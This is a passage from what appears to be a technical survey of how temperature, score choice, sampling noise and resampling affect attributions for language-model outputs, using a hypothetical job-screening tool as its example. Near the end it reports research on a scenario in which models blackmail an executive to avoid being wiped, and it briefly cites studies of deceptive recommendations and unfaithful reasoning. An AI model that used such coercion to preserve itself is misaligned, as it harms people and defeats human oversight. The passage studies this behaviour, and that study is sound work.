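Part of the dispute concerns facts that the company could record. If it saved the sampler's code and the state of its random number generator, and prevented the rounding differences that can change a model's output, anyone with access could rerun the tool on an altered application with the same random draws. The result would be a fact about that system and wouldn't depend on assuming Gumbel noise. Without those records, a definite "yes" or "no" about what would have happened on that occasion is a guess about the sampler, and the company shouldn't present it to an applicant as a finding.

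Whether the draws should stay the same in the imagined case depends on what the person asking wants to know, so no experiment can decide it. An evaluator comparing two models should use the same draws for both to remove luck from the comparison. An applicant who wants to know what to change before applying again needs the probabilities for a fresh run, because the next run will make new draws. An applicant who wants to know whether a different application would have succeeded on the day has a reason to keep the old draws, but even with a perfect record of them, the answer could depend on when the company happened to start the run.

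## How temperature and the choice of score change an attribution

Most answers to the rejected applicant will include attribution scores, because these show which parts of the application made "no" more likely. To compute the scores, the analyst chooses a temperature for the probabilities and a quantity whose change to measure. Either choice can change which part of the application appears to matter most.

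### The gradient of a sampled token's log-probability

Many attribution methods use gradients. A gradient measures how fast a quantity changes when an input changes by a very small amount. At temperature T, the log-probability of the sampled token v is

```
ln p_T(v) = z_v / T − ln Σ_u exp(z_u / T)
```

When an input changes slightly, the first term changes by 1/T times the change in the token's own logit. The second term changes by 1/T times the average change in all the logits, where each logit counts in proportion to its token's probability. With ∇ for the gradient, this gives

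```
∇ ln p_T(v) = (1/T) · [ ∇z_v − Σ_u p_T(u) · ∇z_u ]
```

Temperature enters this formula twice. The factor 1/T multiplies every input's score equally, so it can't change the inputs' ranking. The probabilities p_T(u) can change the ranking because they determine how much each rival token counts in the average. At a low temperature, the score compares the sampled token mainly with its most likely rival, while at a high temperature, unlikely rivals count almost as much as likely ones.

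Suppose that an analyst can vary two features of the application by small amounts. Feature A, perhaps the vagueness of a reference, lowers the logit of "yes" by 1 per unit. Feature B, perhaps the completeness of the form, lowers the logit of "unsure" by 7 per unit. Neither affects the logit of "no", but both make "no" more probable by making another answer less so. At T = 1, A scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and B scores 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. At T = 0.5, the order reverses:

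| Temperature | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "unsure" | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 1.57 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.0007 | 3.76 | 0.02 |

The two scores are equal at a temperature of about 0.92, so lowering T from 1 to 0.9 changes the ranking, even though the application, the weights and the recorded "no" stay the same.

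If the analyst scores the raw logit of "no" instead, both features get an attribution of zero, because neither changes that logit. The applicant would then conclude that neither feature mattered, although each made the rejection more likely.

Truncation also removes competing tokens from the comparison. With T = 1 and top-p at 0.85, the decoder excludes "unsure", so B scores zero and A scores 0.67. These scores hold only for changes small enough to leave the set of allowed tokens the same. A larger change that brought "unsure" back would make the probability of "no" jump, which a gradient can't capture.

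### Very low and very high temperatures

As T approaches zero, the result depends on whether the sampled token was the model's top choice. "No" was not, so its score approaches (1/T) times the difference between the gradients of the "no" and "yes" logits. The ranking of the inputs stabilizes, but the scores grow without limit. At T = 0 the tool never outputs "no", so the log-probability of "no" is minus infinity and has no gradient.

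For the top token, the scores shrink to zero instead, because its probability is so close to 1 that a small change in the application hardly affects it. Feature A's score for "yes" is −0.40 at T = 1 and only −0.01 at T = 0.1. Someone who computed an attribution for a greedy "yes" at a near-zero temperature could conclude that nothing in the application mattered. A score computed at T = 1 avoids this, but it explains the model's preference for "yes" rather than the behaviour of the greedy tool, which would return "yes" after any small change.

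At very high temperatures, all tokens in the vocabulary count equally, including the ones that the screening example ignores. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, changing only the logit of "yes" barely changes the average logit. The ranking of inputs is then close to the ranking by raw logit, unless an input changes many logits at once.

One score keeps the same ranking at every temperature. The logarithm of the odds of "no" against "yes" is

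```
ln [ p_T("no") / p_T("yes") ] = (z_no − z_yes) / T
```

so temperature changes only its scale. Feature A scores 1/T and feature B scores zero. This suits an applicant who wants to know what tilted the odds towards "no" and away from "yes", although it can't explain why "no" came out. Nguyen cites a 2022 study by Yin and Neubig, who found that such contrastive attributions were more interpretable than attributions for one token alone.

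### Small changes and whole lines

Gradients describe the effect of very small changes, but adding or removing a whole line of an application is not a small change. Adding a full unit of feature A at T = 1 would raise the probability of "no" from 0.30 to 0.48. Adding a full unit of B would raise it only to 0.33, because B takes probability from "unsure", which had just 0.1. By this measure A matters far more, even at the temperature where B has the higher gradient score.

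Deletion avoids this problem, but its results still depend on temperature. Suppose the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "unsure" are 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at T = 1. Deleting a line about a missing certificate changes them to 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, while deleting a line about a career change instead gives 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25. Either deletion halves the probability of "no", so each line scores ln 2, or 0.69. At T = 0.5, the certificate line scores 1.64 and the career line 1.35. The certificate line scores higher because deleting it strengthens "yes", the most likely answer, and a low temperature magnifies that advantage.

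### Which probabilities the software reports

To explain what the tool did, an analyst therefore needs probabilities at the temperature the tool used. By default, vLLM returns log-probabilities calculated before temperature is applied, but developers can change this with the `--logprobs-mode` setting. Its "processed" option returns log-probabilities after all adjustments, including temperature, top-p and top-k.

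Two companies running the same tool at T = 0.5 could therefore log different probabilities for the same "no", and readers couldn't tell which probability a log contained unless it also recorded the mode.

Raw values are better for some purposes. Moslonka and colleagues detect likely errors by using the entropy of each token's distribution as a measure of the model's uncertainty, and raw log-probabilities keep that measure stable when a user lowers the temperature. However, the tool generated the rejected applicant's answer at its actual settings, so explaining that answer calls for values that reflect those settings.

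An analyst can convert raw probabilities to the tool's temperature, but this requires the probabilities of the other candidate tokens as well as the sampled one, and commercial services return only a few per position. OpenAI's interface allowed at most 20 when Moslonka and colleagues wrote. The missing tokens usually have little total probability. In 180,000 tokens from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open model, the median probability outside the top ten was below 0.0001. Converting to a temperature below 1 shrinks this missing share, and converting to one above 1 enlarges it.

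### HETA's stability test

One attribution method appears to escape the effect of temperature. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three measurements of how an input token i affects the prediction of a target token:

```
score_i = M_i · (β · S_i + γ · I_i)
```

M_i is token i's share of the attention flowing to the target position, so a token with no path to the target scores zero. S_i measures curvature, meaning how the gradient changes with the input, which can reveal effects that a gradient at one point misses. I_i is the KL divergence between the next-token distributions with and without token i. β and γ both default to 0.5.

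Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA at temperatures of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, combined with three values of top-p, three of top-k and two of the repetition penalty. They ran all 54 combinations with three random seeds on four models and measured how much three measures of attribution quality changed across the settings. The largest change in any measure was between 0.6 and 0.9 percent for HETA, compared with between 2.1 and 5.2 percent for nine other methods. They credit HETA's design, which they believe separates attribution from the randomness of decoding.

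The change is unlikely to come from the scoring itself, because HETA's formulas use the model's ordinary softmax probabilities and contain no sampling temperature, top-p or top-k. For a fixed text and target, its scores would be identical at all 54 settings, apart from random error in estimating the curvature.

Some methods that did worse also produce scores that can't depend on temperature when the text is fixed. Attention rollout, for example, combines attention weights across the model's layers and doesn't use the output probabilities, yet its quality measures changed by 2.1 to 4.0 percent. That variation must have another source, most likely different generated text or randomness in the evaluation. Pramanik and colleagues don't specify which text they regenerated at each setting, so we can't separate these causes from their results.

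The test is therefore evidence that HETA's average quality stays about the same when decoding produces different text, but the scores for individual texts could still change a lot. One of the three measures is also hard to interpret. It subtracts the attribution given to an irrelevant passage from the attribution given to the passage that contains the answer. Because the scores for each text sum to 1, the result should never exceed 1, but the reported values for HETA range from 4.25 to 5.10. The definition must leave out some rescaling.

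Perfect stability would not always be desirable. If the screening tool samples at T = 0.5, feature A does more than feature B to make "no" likely. A gradient score fixed at T = 1 would consistently rank B first, but that ranking would describe the model at a temperature the company didn't use.

### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen's *Attribution Contract* is a way to state such choices explicitly. Its five parts, whose initials spell SCOPE, are the score, the conditioning (what stays fixed), the output, the process and the eligible features (what may receive credit).

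Temperature is part of the score if the analyst uses probabilities computed after temperature is applied, and part of the process if the analyst wants to explain text that the tool sampled, so it is not a separate item in this list.

An omitted part can lead to what Nguyen calls the *self-attribution fallacy*, which means treating credit given to the model's own earlier words as evidence that the prompt didn't matter. Suppose a model's summary of a document includes a false statement, and most of the attribution for a word in that statement goes to the words the model had just written. An analyst who concludes that the document wasn't responsible would look for a fix in how the model generates text, but an attribution restricted to the document might point to one of its passages.

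Nguyen measured how attribution was divided among the parts of the context for OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, on 120 short factual questions. The model's own earlier words received 29 percent, the question 25 percent, the system prompt, which contains general instructions, 10 percent, and formatting tokens, many of which carry no content, 36 percent. Someone who read all these scores as the prompt's influence would misread more than a quarter of the total, because that share belongs to the model's own earlier words.

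Holding the model's earlier words fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63 and shared only about half of their top five tokens. Omitting the model's own words from the original scores would therefore not have corrected the error.

An analyst can make the same mistake with a screening model that reasons before answering, as in the AttriCoT example of the employment gap.

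### Logit, log-probability and probability

Nguyen also kept everything else fixed and changed only the score. The table gives the average agreement between the resulting rankings of prompt tokens.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

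The last row is surprising because simple gradients at the actual prompt would rank the inputs identically for both scores. The gradient of a probability is the gradient of its logarithm multiplied by the probability, and this factor is the same for every input.

The difference arises because Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, which moves from a blank input to the real one in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way. The target token's probability changes from step to step, and steps where it is high count more when the score is the probability than when it is the log-probability. The low correlation therefore depends on the attribution method as well as the score.

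Numerical error may contribute too. When Integrated Gradients is computed exactly, the scores for all inputs add up to the total change in the model's output. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts, and the chosen experts can change suddenly between steps. In a test on 60 questions, the typical mismatch between the summed scores and the total change was 56 percent of that change with 20 steps, 121 percent with 50 and 47 percent with 200. When Nguyen kept the choice of experts fixed, the mismatch fell from 37 percent with 50 steps to 17 percent with 200. The things an attribution holds fixed can therefore include decisions inside the model that users never see.

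The scores were still informative. Deleting tokens in order of their attribution scores reduced the target's score faster than deleting them in random order for 91 percent of targets. Adding tokens back in order of importance beat random order for 78 percent. The size of the mismatch was only weakly correlated with these results (−0.26 and −0.22). Rejecting every attribution whose scores failed to add up would therefore discard many useful rankings.

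The experiments used greedy decoding, so every explained token was the model's top choice at its position. Answers were at most 16 tokens long, and the shares of attribution came from the raw logit. The experiments don't show how strongly the choice of score affects a less likely token, such as the recorded "no", or how the shares would change in a long chain of thought.

### Scores for the whole next-token distribution

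Explaining the distribution requires a score that covers all the answers. KL divergence between the original and changed distributions is a natural choice, but its gradient is always zero at the original prompt. The divergence can't be negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so the original prompt is a minimum.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, solve this by measuring how steeply the valley curves. For small changes Δz in the logits, the divergence is approximately

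```
KL ≈ (1 / 2T²) · Σ_u p_T(u) · (Δz_u − m)²,   where m = Σ_u p_T(u) · Δz_u
```

The sum is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the token probabilities. Liu and colleagues use this formula at T = 1, but it works for any temperature.

A small change of ε units in the application gives a divergence of 0.12ε² for feature A and 2.2ε² for feature B at T = 1. At T = 0.5, the divergences are 0.34ε² and 2.1ε². Feature B therefore affects the distribution more at both temperatures, although feature A matters more for "no" at T = 0.5. Both results are correct for their targets, but an applicant who received the result for the distribution as an explanation of the "no" would be misled.

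Computing the full effect of every prompt token on the distribution takes many backward passes. Liu and colleagues' *Fisher Scope* needs only one, because it uses only the direction in the model's final internal state to which the distribution is most sensitive. In one test, using up to 256 directions improved the results only slightly.

*Semantic Scope*, from the same paper, scores the logit of one chosen token. Llama-3.2 3B's translation of Dante shows how this differs from Fisher Scope. The Italian "mondo" has an obvious translation, "world", so the model gives it a high probability and either score works. For a phrase that means roughly "I pray thee to bring me to another's mind", the model spreads its probability over several possible openings. Semantic Scope would explain only one of them, chosen arbitrarily, while Fisher Scope traces the whole set back to the Italian phrase.

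Their third method, *Temperature Scope*, measures which tokens affect the length of the vector that represents the model's final internal state. Lengthening this vector scales up all the logits, which widens the gaps between them just as a lower sampling temperature does. The method therefore finds the parts of the prompt that make the model more or less confident. Its name is confusing because its scores don't depend on the sampling temperature T that the company chose, which is applied only after the network has finished its calculation.

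Liu and colleagues compared these methods with older ones on six open models and two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating German into English. They removed the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell. Fisher Scope or Temperature Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Of the remaining two comparisons, one was inconclusive and Integrated Gradients did better in the other.

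This is surprising because the test measures the effect on one word, while the best-scoring methods don't use that word. Liu and colleagues suggest that likely predictions depend most on the same tokens that change the whole distribution. The margins were often small, however. For Llama-3.2 1B on the last-word task, both methods scored 1.32 and Semantic Scope scored 1.30. The test also concerns the correct word, which often has a high probability under a capable model, so it gives less reason to use a distribution-wide score for an unlikely answer.

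Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, keep the possible outputs separate. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for producing them, calculates the direct effects of input tokens and internal features on each output logit in the graph. The features are patterns of activity that an auxiliary network was trained to identify, and "error nodes" represent the activity that the features don't capture.

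In a graph of the screening example, feature A would have a link of −1 to "yes", and feature B a link of −7 to "unsure". Neither would have a link to "no", so someone who looked only at the "no" node would miss both, as with the raw logit. But the complete set of links is enough to calculate their scores for "no" at any temperature, by weighting each link by the rival's probability. A single log-probability score can't be converted between temperatures because it has already combined the effects on all the rivals.

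### The pluralist answer

The Attribution Contract suggests a fourth, pluralist answer to the dispute over whether to explain the response, the distribution or the decoding policy, in which the right target depends on the question someone asks. Nguyen argues that methods that seem to compete often answer different questions. The three Jacobian Scopes, for instance, differ only in the score.

The contract can also express all three targets for the screening tool:

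| Part of the contract | The recorded "no" | The distribution | The decoding policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Log-probability of "no" | Change in all three probabilities | Probability of "no" |
| Conditioning | Model and settings | Model and settings | Model and application |
| Output | One answer | The outcome distribution | The tool's tendency to say "no" |
| Process | Sampling at the tool's settings | Sampling at the tool's settings | Any decoding policy available to the company |
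| Eligible features | Lines of the application | Lines of the application | Temperature, truncation and other settings |

Nguyen leaves the choice of contract to the application, and a company might exploit this by calculating several attributions and showing the applicant the least embarrassing one. With the raw logit, it could even report that neither the vague reference nor the completed form had any effect.

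A pluralist can reply that a contract also rules out some attributions, because once the company has named the question, an attribution can fail to answer it. Nguyen requires a test to change only the eligible features, keep the fixed parts fixed and measure the same score. When the target is a response the model has already written, the test must measure that response again instead of generating a new one. An attribution at T = 1 does not explain a tool that samples at T = 0.5, even if the company calculated it accurately.

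This reply works only if the company chooses the contract before it sees the scores, or at least publishes it with them. The pluralist view also doesn't determine who gets to ask the question. An applicant may want an explanation of the "no", while the company's engineers want one of the distribution and a regulator wants one of the decision to sample at all. The engineers' attribution may be numerically correct without answering the applicant's question.

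## Telling the effect of an input from sampling noise

Most of the scores in the previous section come from token probabilities. People who can see only a model's answers usually edit the input, run the model again and compare the answers. If the model samples its answers, this comparison can mislead them. Suppose a model says "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3, and an edit doesn't change these probabilities. The chance of a "yes" before the edit and a "no" after it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The reverse order is just as likely, so the two answers differ 42 percent of the time.

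In the screening example, which has three possible answers, two runs of the same application differ 54 percent of the time. When the first run gives a "no", as in the earlier example of the added comma, the second differs 70 percent of the time. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found a similar asymmetry when it sampled five reasoning traces for each of many moral dilemmas. A large share of the recommendations that were deceptive at first became honest on resampling, while honest ones changed much less often. Some asymmetry will appear whenever one answer is rarer than the other, so anyone who starts from a rare answer should expect it to change on resampling.

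### How many runs an effect needs

The obvious remedy is to run each version many times and compare the rates. If the true rates are p and q, and m is their average, the number of runs needed on each side is roughly

```
n ≈ 7.85 · 2m(1 − m) / (p − q)²
```

The constant 7.85 reflects two common standards: a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when the edit does nothing (the 5 percent level) and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80 percent power). Telling a rate of 0.6 from 0.5 takes about 390 runs of each version. Detecting the effect of the employment gap, which raised the probability of "no" from 0.15 to 0.3, takes only about 120. Detecting a difference of three percentage points, from 0.50 to 0.53, takes about 4,400. Reusing the same random draws for both versions can reduce these numbers, but few outsiders can control the draws.

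Longer responses have no obvious rate to compare. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, draw several responses to the original prompt and several to an edited one, and measure how similar they are in meaning. They compare the similarities among responses to the original prompt with the similarities between those responses and the responses to the edited prompt. If the edit did nothing, it shouldn't matter which prompt a response came from, so they shuffle the responses between the two groups many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

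This test works for any model that returns text, but it needs enough runs. With three responses to each of two prompts, the six responses can be split into two equal groups in only 20 ways, so even the most extreme result has a p-value of about 0.05. The test also detects only differences that the similarity measure picks up. Rauba and colleagues warn that finding no shift in meaning doesn't prove that the two output distributions are the same.

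### Pooling many inputs

A large effect can be clear from a single question. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74 percent of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it still preferred the woman 70 percent of the time. The candidate first presented as a woman was therefore preferred 74 percent of the time before the swap and 30 percent after it, a far larger drop than sampling noise could explain. The model's explanations never mentioned gender.

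For smaller effects, Matton and colleagues combine evidence from many questions, because estimates from a few responses per question vary too much. Their statistical model assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size across a dataset, though the direction may differ between questions. This makes better use of each response, but the estimate for one applicant depends partly on how the language model treated other applicants.

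In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) draw only one response to each version of an input, but they test between 766 and 2,500 inputs per concept. In one of their tasks, which is much like the screening example, a model reads a résumé and a job description and decides whether to interview the candidate. For each input, they create one version that emphasises a concept, such as Spanish fluency, and one that removes it, then count the pairs that received different decisions.

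Sampling noise alone makes the outcomes differ in many pairs, but if the edit has no effect, the differences should go in each direction equally often. McNemar's test checks whether one direction is more common than chance would plausibly explain. On loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often over 2,500 inputs, a net difference of about 90 approvals. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on three tasks, and most of the effects they reported were between 2 and 6 points.

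They repeated the loan test with five random seeds on one model. A gender effect appeared in all five runs and an English proficiency effect in four, and neither effect changed direction between runs. They also planted hidden biases in a model's instructions and detected 85 percent of them, always in the right direction. However, only 67 percent of the reported effects have 95 percent confidence intervals that exclude zero, which is surprising after such a strict test. The smaller effects need replication.

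The method also can't explain an individual decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* illustrates its finding with two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about religion. The model rejected one and approved the other. Because the model responded only once to each version, the decisions could have differed by chance. The evidence that religion mattered comes from the other 2,499 pairs.

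### What survives a no-change control

A no-change control repeats the original input and counts how often the answer changes anyway. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, used one to check a common test of whether a model's reasoning discloses what caused its answer. They gave two small open models math problems at a temperature of 0.7. When a model got one wrong, they asked again with a hint that suggested the right answer. If the model then gave that answer without mentioning the hint, its reasoning appeared to omit the cause of the answer.

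They collected 185 such cases from Llama-3.1-8B and 70 from Qwen-2.5-7B. But a model can get a problem right on a second attempt without the hint, as Llama did on 59 percent of its problems. After two retries, 47 of Llama's 185 problems and 20 of Qwen's 70 remained unsolved, so roughly a quarter of the apparent effects passed this stricter check.

The hint may still have helped in the other cases. It might have raised the chance of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.95, and a model with a 0.5 chance would usually solve the problem within two retries without it. Failing twice also doesn't prove that the model needed the hint, since a model with a 0.2 chance of success fails twice 64 percent of the time. Angdembay and colleagues therefore describe their label as a record of an observed change, not proof of what the hint caused in that run.

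Even a change in the output distribution may have little to do with the meaning of an edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where gender should not have mattered. An 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence, altering about as many tokens, the model changed its answer 14.1 percent of the time. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable.

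They then applied both controls to an earlier study of medical advice, which had concluded that models were sensitive to gender and writing style. They tested two Llama models on 100 patient descriptions with three yes-or-no questions, which gives six combinations of question and model for each edit. The table shows in how many of the six the edit had a larger effect than repeating the unchanged prompt, and in how many it had a larger effect than a paraphrase.

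| Edit | Larger than repeated runs | Larger than a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the patient's gender | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Remove the patient's gender | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Add uncertain language | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Add colourful language | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Fourteen effects therefore exceeded sampling noise, but only two of those also exceeded the effect of a paraphrase. The second column uses a lenient criterion, because it counts a combination if any of five measures was significant. Five of the 120 individual tests behind that column were significant.

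These controls can still detect real effects. When Yang and colleagues made the same gender swaps and asked "Is this patient male?", the two models changed their answers 87 and 96 percent of the time. In a test with 4,472 biographies, changing a person's gender to female lowered the log-odds that a model would call them a professor rather than a nurse by about 0.5. This effect was clear in the probabilities, but someone who compared only the answers could easily have missed it, because for the larger of the two models tested, the gender swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did.

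The main dispute is whether a paraphrase is the right comparison. It may change the meaning slightly, which makes the control too strict, and with only 100 patient descriptions a modest effect can go undetected. The right comparison also depends on what the analyst wants to explain. If rewording a line would change the probability of "no" as much as deleting it does, the deletion still had an effect, but the company can't claim that the effect came from the employment gap itself. An applicant who wants to improve the application might still find it useful to know that the wording matters so much.

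Other effects have held up under repeated runs. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) measured how accuracy changes when certain words are suppressed, first with a single greedy run per condition and then with five sampled runs on up to 300 questions per dataset. The standard deviation across the sampled runs was mostly 2 percentage points or less, and the methods kept the same order to within that variation. But average accuracy over 300 questions would have a standard deviation of only 2.9 points even if every answer were a coin flip. The check therefore supports the average effects, but individual answers might still have changed often.

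### Shapley values

All these tests change one thing at a time, which can mislead even without noise. Two lines that state the same fact can both score zero, because deleting one leaves the other. If the answer instead requires both lines, deleting either one removes the whole effect, so each gets full credit. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members, solves both problems by considering every subset of the lines.

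Let v(S) be the *payoff* when the prompt contains only the features in the set S. For n features, the score of feature i is

```
φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]
```

The sum runs over all subsets that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The result is the same as adding the features one by one in every possible order and averaging how much the payoff rises when i is added. If two lines state the same fact, each gets half the credit.

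Shapley values satisfy several axioms. *Efficiency* requires the scores to sum to the payoff of the full prompt minus the payoff of the empty one. *Symmetry* requires equal scores for features that contribute equally to every subset, and the *null player* axiom requires a score of zero for a feature that never changes the payoff. These axioms assume that each subset has one fixed payoff, which isn't true if the model samples its answers.

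### Redraws, caching and averages in llmSHAP

Naudot and colleagues studied this problem in November 2025. Their method, llmSHAP, first runs the model on the full prompt to get a reference answer. It then runs the model on subsets of the features and converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. The payoff for each subset is the cosine similarity between its answer's vector and the reference answer's, so the payoff falls when removing features makes the answer less similar in meaning to the reference.

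With two features, a and b, the scores are

```
φ_a = ½ [v(a) − v(none)] + ½ [v(a,b) − v(b)]
φ_b = ½ [v(b) − v(none)] + ½ [v(a,b) − v(a)]
```

The payoff v(a) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels when the scores are added. But if the software reruns the model each time it needs v(a), it may get two different values, which won't cancel. Suppose the payoff is 0.2 with neither feature, 0.5 with b alone and 1.0 with both, and that a alone gives 0.4 on the first draw and 0.6 on the second. The scores should sum to 0.8, but they fall short by half the difference between the draws, or 0.1.

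| Payoff used for a alone | Score of a | Score of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, then 0.6 (fresh draws) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 both times (cached) | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 both times (cached) | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 both times (average) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Caching means saving the first answer for each subset and reusing it. As the middle rows show, this restores the correct sum, but which feature ranks first depends on which draw was saved. Naudot and colleagues prove that cached scores satisfy all three rules, and warn that caching can make the model look less random than it is.

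The null player rule guarantees a score of zero only for a line of the application that doesn't change the saved numbers. A line that has no effect on the model can still get a nonzero score, because the software draws one answer with the line and another without it, and these can differ by chance. Caching doesn't prevent this, because the two prompts are different subsets with separate saved answers.

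Averaging many draws for each subset brings the scores closer to those computed from the *expected payoffs*, the averages that endless sampling would give. Each subset has one expected payoff, so scores computed from these payoffs follow the Shapley rules exactly, and a line with no effect on the model scores zero. Estimates from a finite number of draws still break the sum rule if the software computes a new average each time it needs a subset's payoff. Saving one average per subset fixes that too, though the scores still contain some noise, which shrinks with more draws.

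Cached scores therefore explain one fixed set of samples, most of which come from shortened prompts that nobody submitted. Averaged scores come closer to explaining the output distribution, but they still measure similarity to a single reference answer. If the model answered "yes" when the analyst reran the full application, the scores would explain closeness to "yes", so the analyst should use the recorded "no" as the reference to explain the applicant's rejection.

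Naudot and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini lists of symptoms at a temperature of 0.2 and asked it to name the most likely disease, treating each symptom as one feature. They compared three methods that need less computation with Shapley values calculated from fresh draws. The cached version agreed with those values most consistently as the number of symptoms changed. Agreement fluctuated most for leave-one-out, and a method that considers subsets of only three neighbouring symptoms at a time was in between.

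With ten features, fresh draws take about 10,000 model calls and caching takes 1,024. The three-symptom window needs at most 64 different prompts, and leave-one-out needs 11. The window method gives up both efficiency and symmetry to reduce the number of prompts. The scores from fresh draws serve as the standard for comparison, but they are noisy too, so a method could disagree with them and be closer to the expected payoffs. The low temperature probably kept this noise small, so the results don't show how the methods compare when answers vary as much as in the screening example.

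For a one-token answer, an analyst with access to the probabilities can avoid sampling by setting the payoff to 1 for "no" and 0 for anything else. The expected payoff is then the probability of "no". Suppose this probability is 0.30 for the full application, 0.15 without the line about the employment gap, 0.15 without the line about a missing certificate, and 0.10 without either. Each line gets a Shapley value of 0.10, and together they account for the whole 0.20 rise from 0.10 to 0.30. Leave-one-out would give each line 0.15, for a total of 0.30.

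If the model reasons before it answers, these probabilities have to come from repeated runs. An application with ten lines has 1,024 subsets of lines, so 100 runs of each would take 102,400 runs for one applicant.

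## What resampling shows about a single chain of thought

Reading one chain of thought is quicker than doing 102,400 runs, but it doesn't establish whether a particular sentence affected the answer. Suppose the recorded reasoning contains the sentence "The applicant has been out of work for a long time" and ends in "no". That sentence may be the reason for the rejection, but the model might also have answered "no" without it, or earlier text might already have made "no" almost certain. Resampling from just before the sentence can test this by showing whether the answers change when the model continues differently.

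### The effect of one sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) ran this test on an open 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved 25 to 75 percent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

The first experiment used an older test that interrupts the reasoning after each sentence and makes the model answer at once. Calculations had the largest effects on this test. But an earlier sentence may have made the calculation inevitable, for example by choosing the method, and the test misses that sentence's effect if the model has to answer before carrying out the plan. When the model could finish its reasoning from each point, sentences that stated plans or expressed doubt had larger effects than calculations.

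For each sentence S, they compared 100 rollouts that started just before S with 100 that started just after it. They discarded rollouts in which the model replaced S with a sentence of similar meaning, because these reveal little about what happens without S. The *importance* of S is the KL divergence between the two sets of answers:

```
importance(S) = KL( answers when a different sentence replaces S ‖ answers when S stays )
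```

Suppose the probabilities of "yes", "no" and "unsure" are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 after the sentence about being out of work, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when the model writes something different there. The importance is then 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.5), or 0.09.

### Ideas that come back

In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues point out that a model often restates an idea a few sentences after an analyst has removed it. To measure this, the analyst resamples from the removed sentence's position and finds the most similar sentence in the new text. If it is similar enough, the analyst resamples again from there, repeating the process until no sentence is similar enough. The number of rounds in which the idea reappears is its *resilience*.

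They also define a stricter importance score, importance++, which uses only rollouts in which nothing similar to S appears later. Suppose the screening model ends in "no" half the time after a sentence about missing recent experience. When it writes something else there, the idea returns later in 80 percent of rollouts, and half of those end in "no". Only a tenth of the other rollouts do. The overall chance of "no" is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, so removing the sentence seems to make little difference. If we count only "no" and "not no" as outcomes, the ordinary importance is 0.013, while importance++, which uses only the rollouts where the idea never returns, is 0.37.

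Importance++, the stricter score, can exaggerate a sentence's effect because the analyst doesn't choose which rollouts avoid the idea. If the model tends to mention missing experience only after other text has made "no" likely, few of the rollouts that never mention it will end in rejection, even if the sentence has no effect. A score near zero is therefore more convincing than a large one.

### Self-preservation in the blackmail scenario

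Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario that Lynch and colleagues published in 2025. A model plays Alex, an email assistant at a consulting firm. The emails reveal that the firm's new chief technology officer will wipe Alex at 5 pm, and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair.

The researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four open reasoning models and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. Another model sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. Many chains contained sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which a reader would naturally take as the motive for the blackmail.

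Resampling gave little support to that reading. Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, surviving about one to four rounds, and their importance++ was only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail scored higher. The ordinary importance score was roughly equal for all types of sentence, so it could not have distinguished sentences that planned the blackmail from those that stated the motive.

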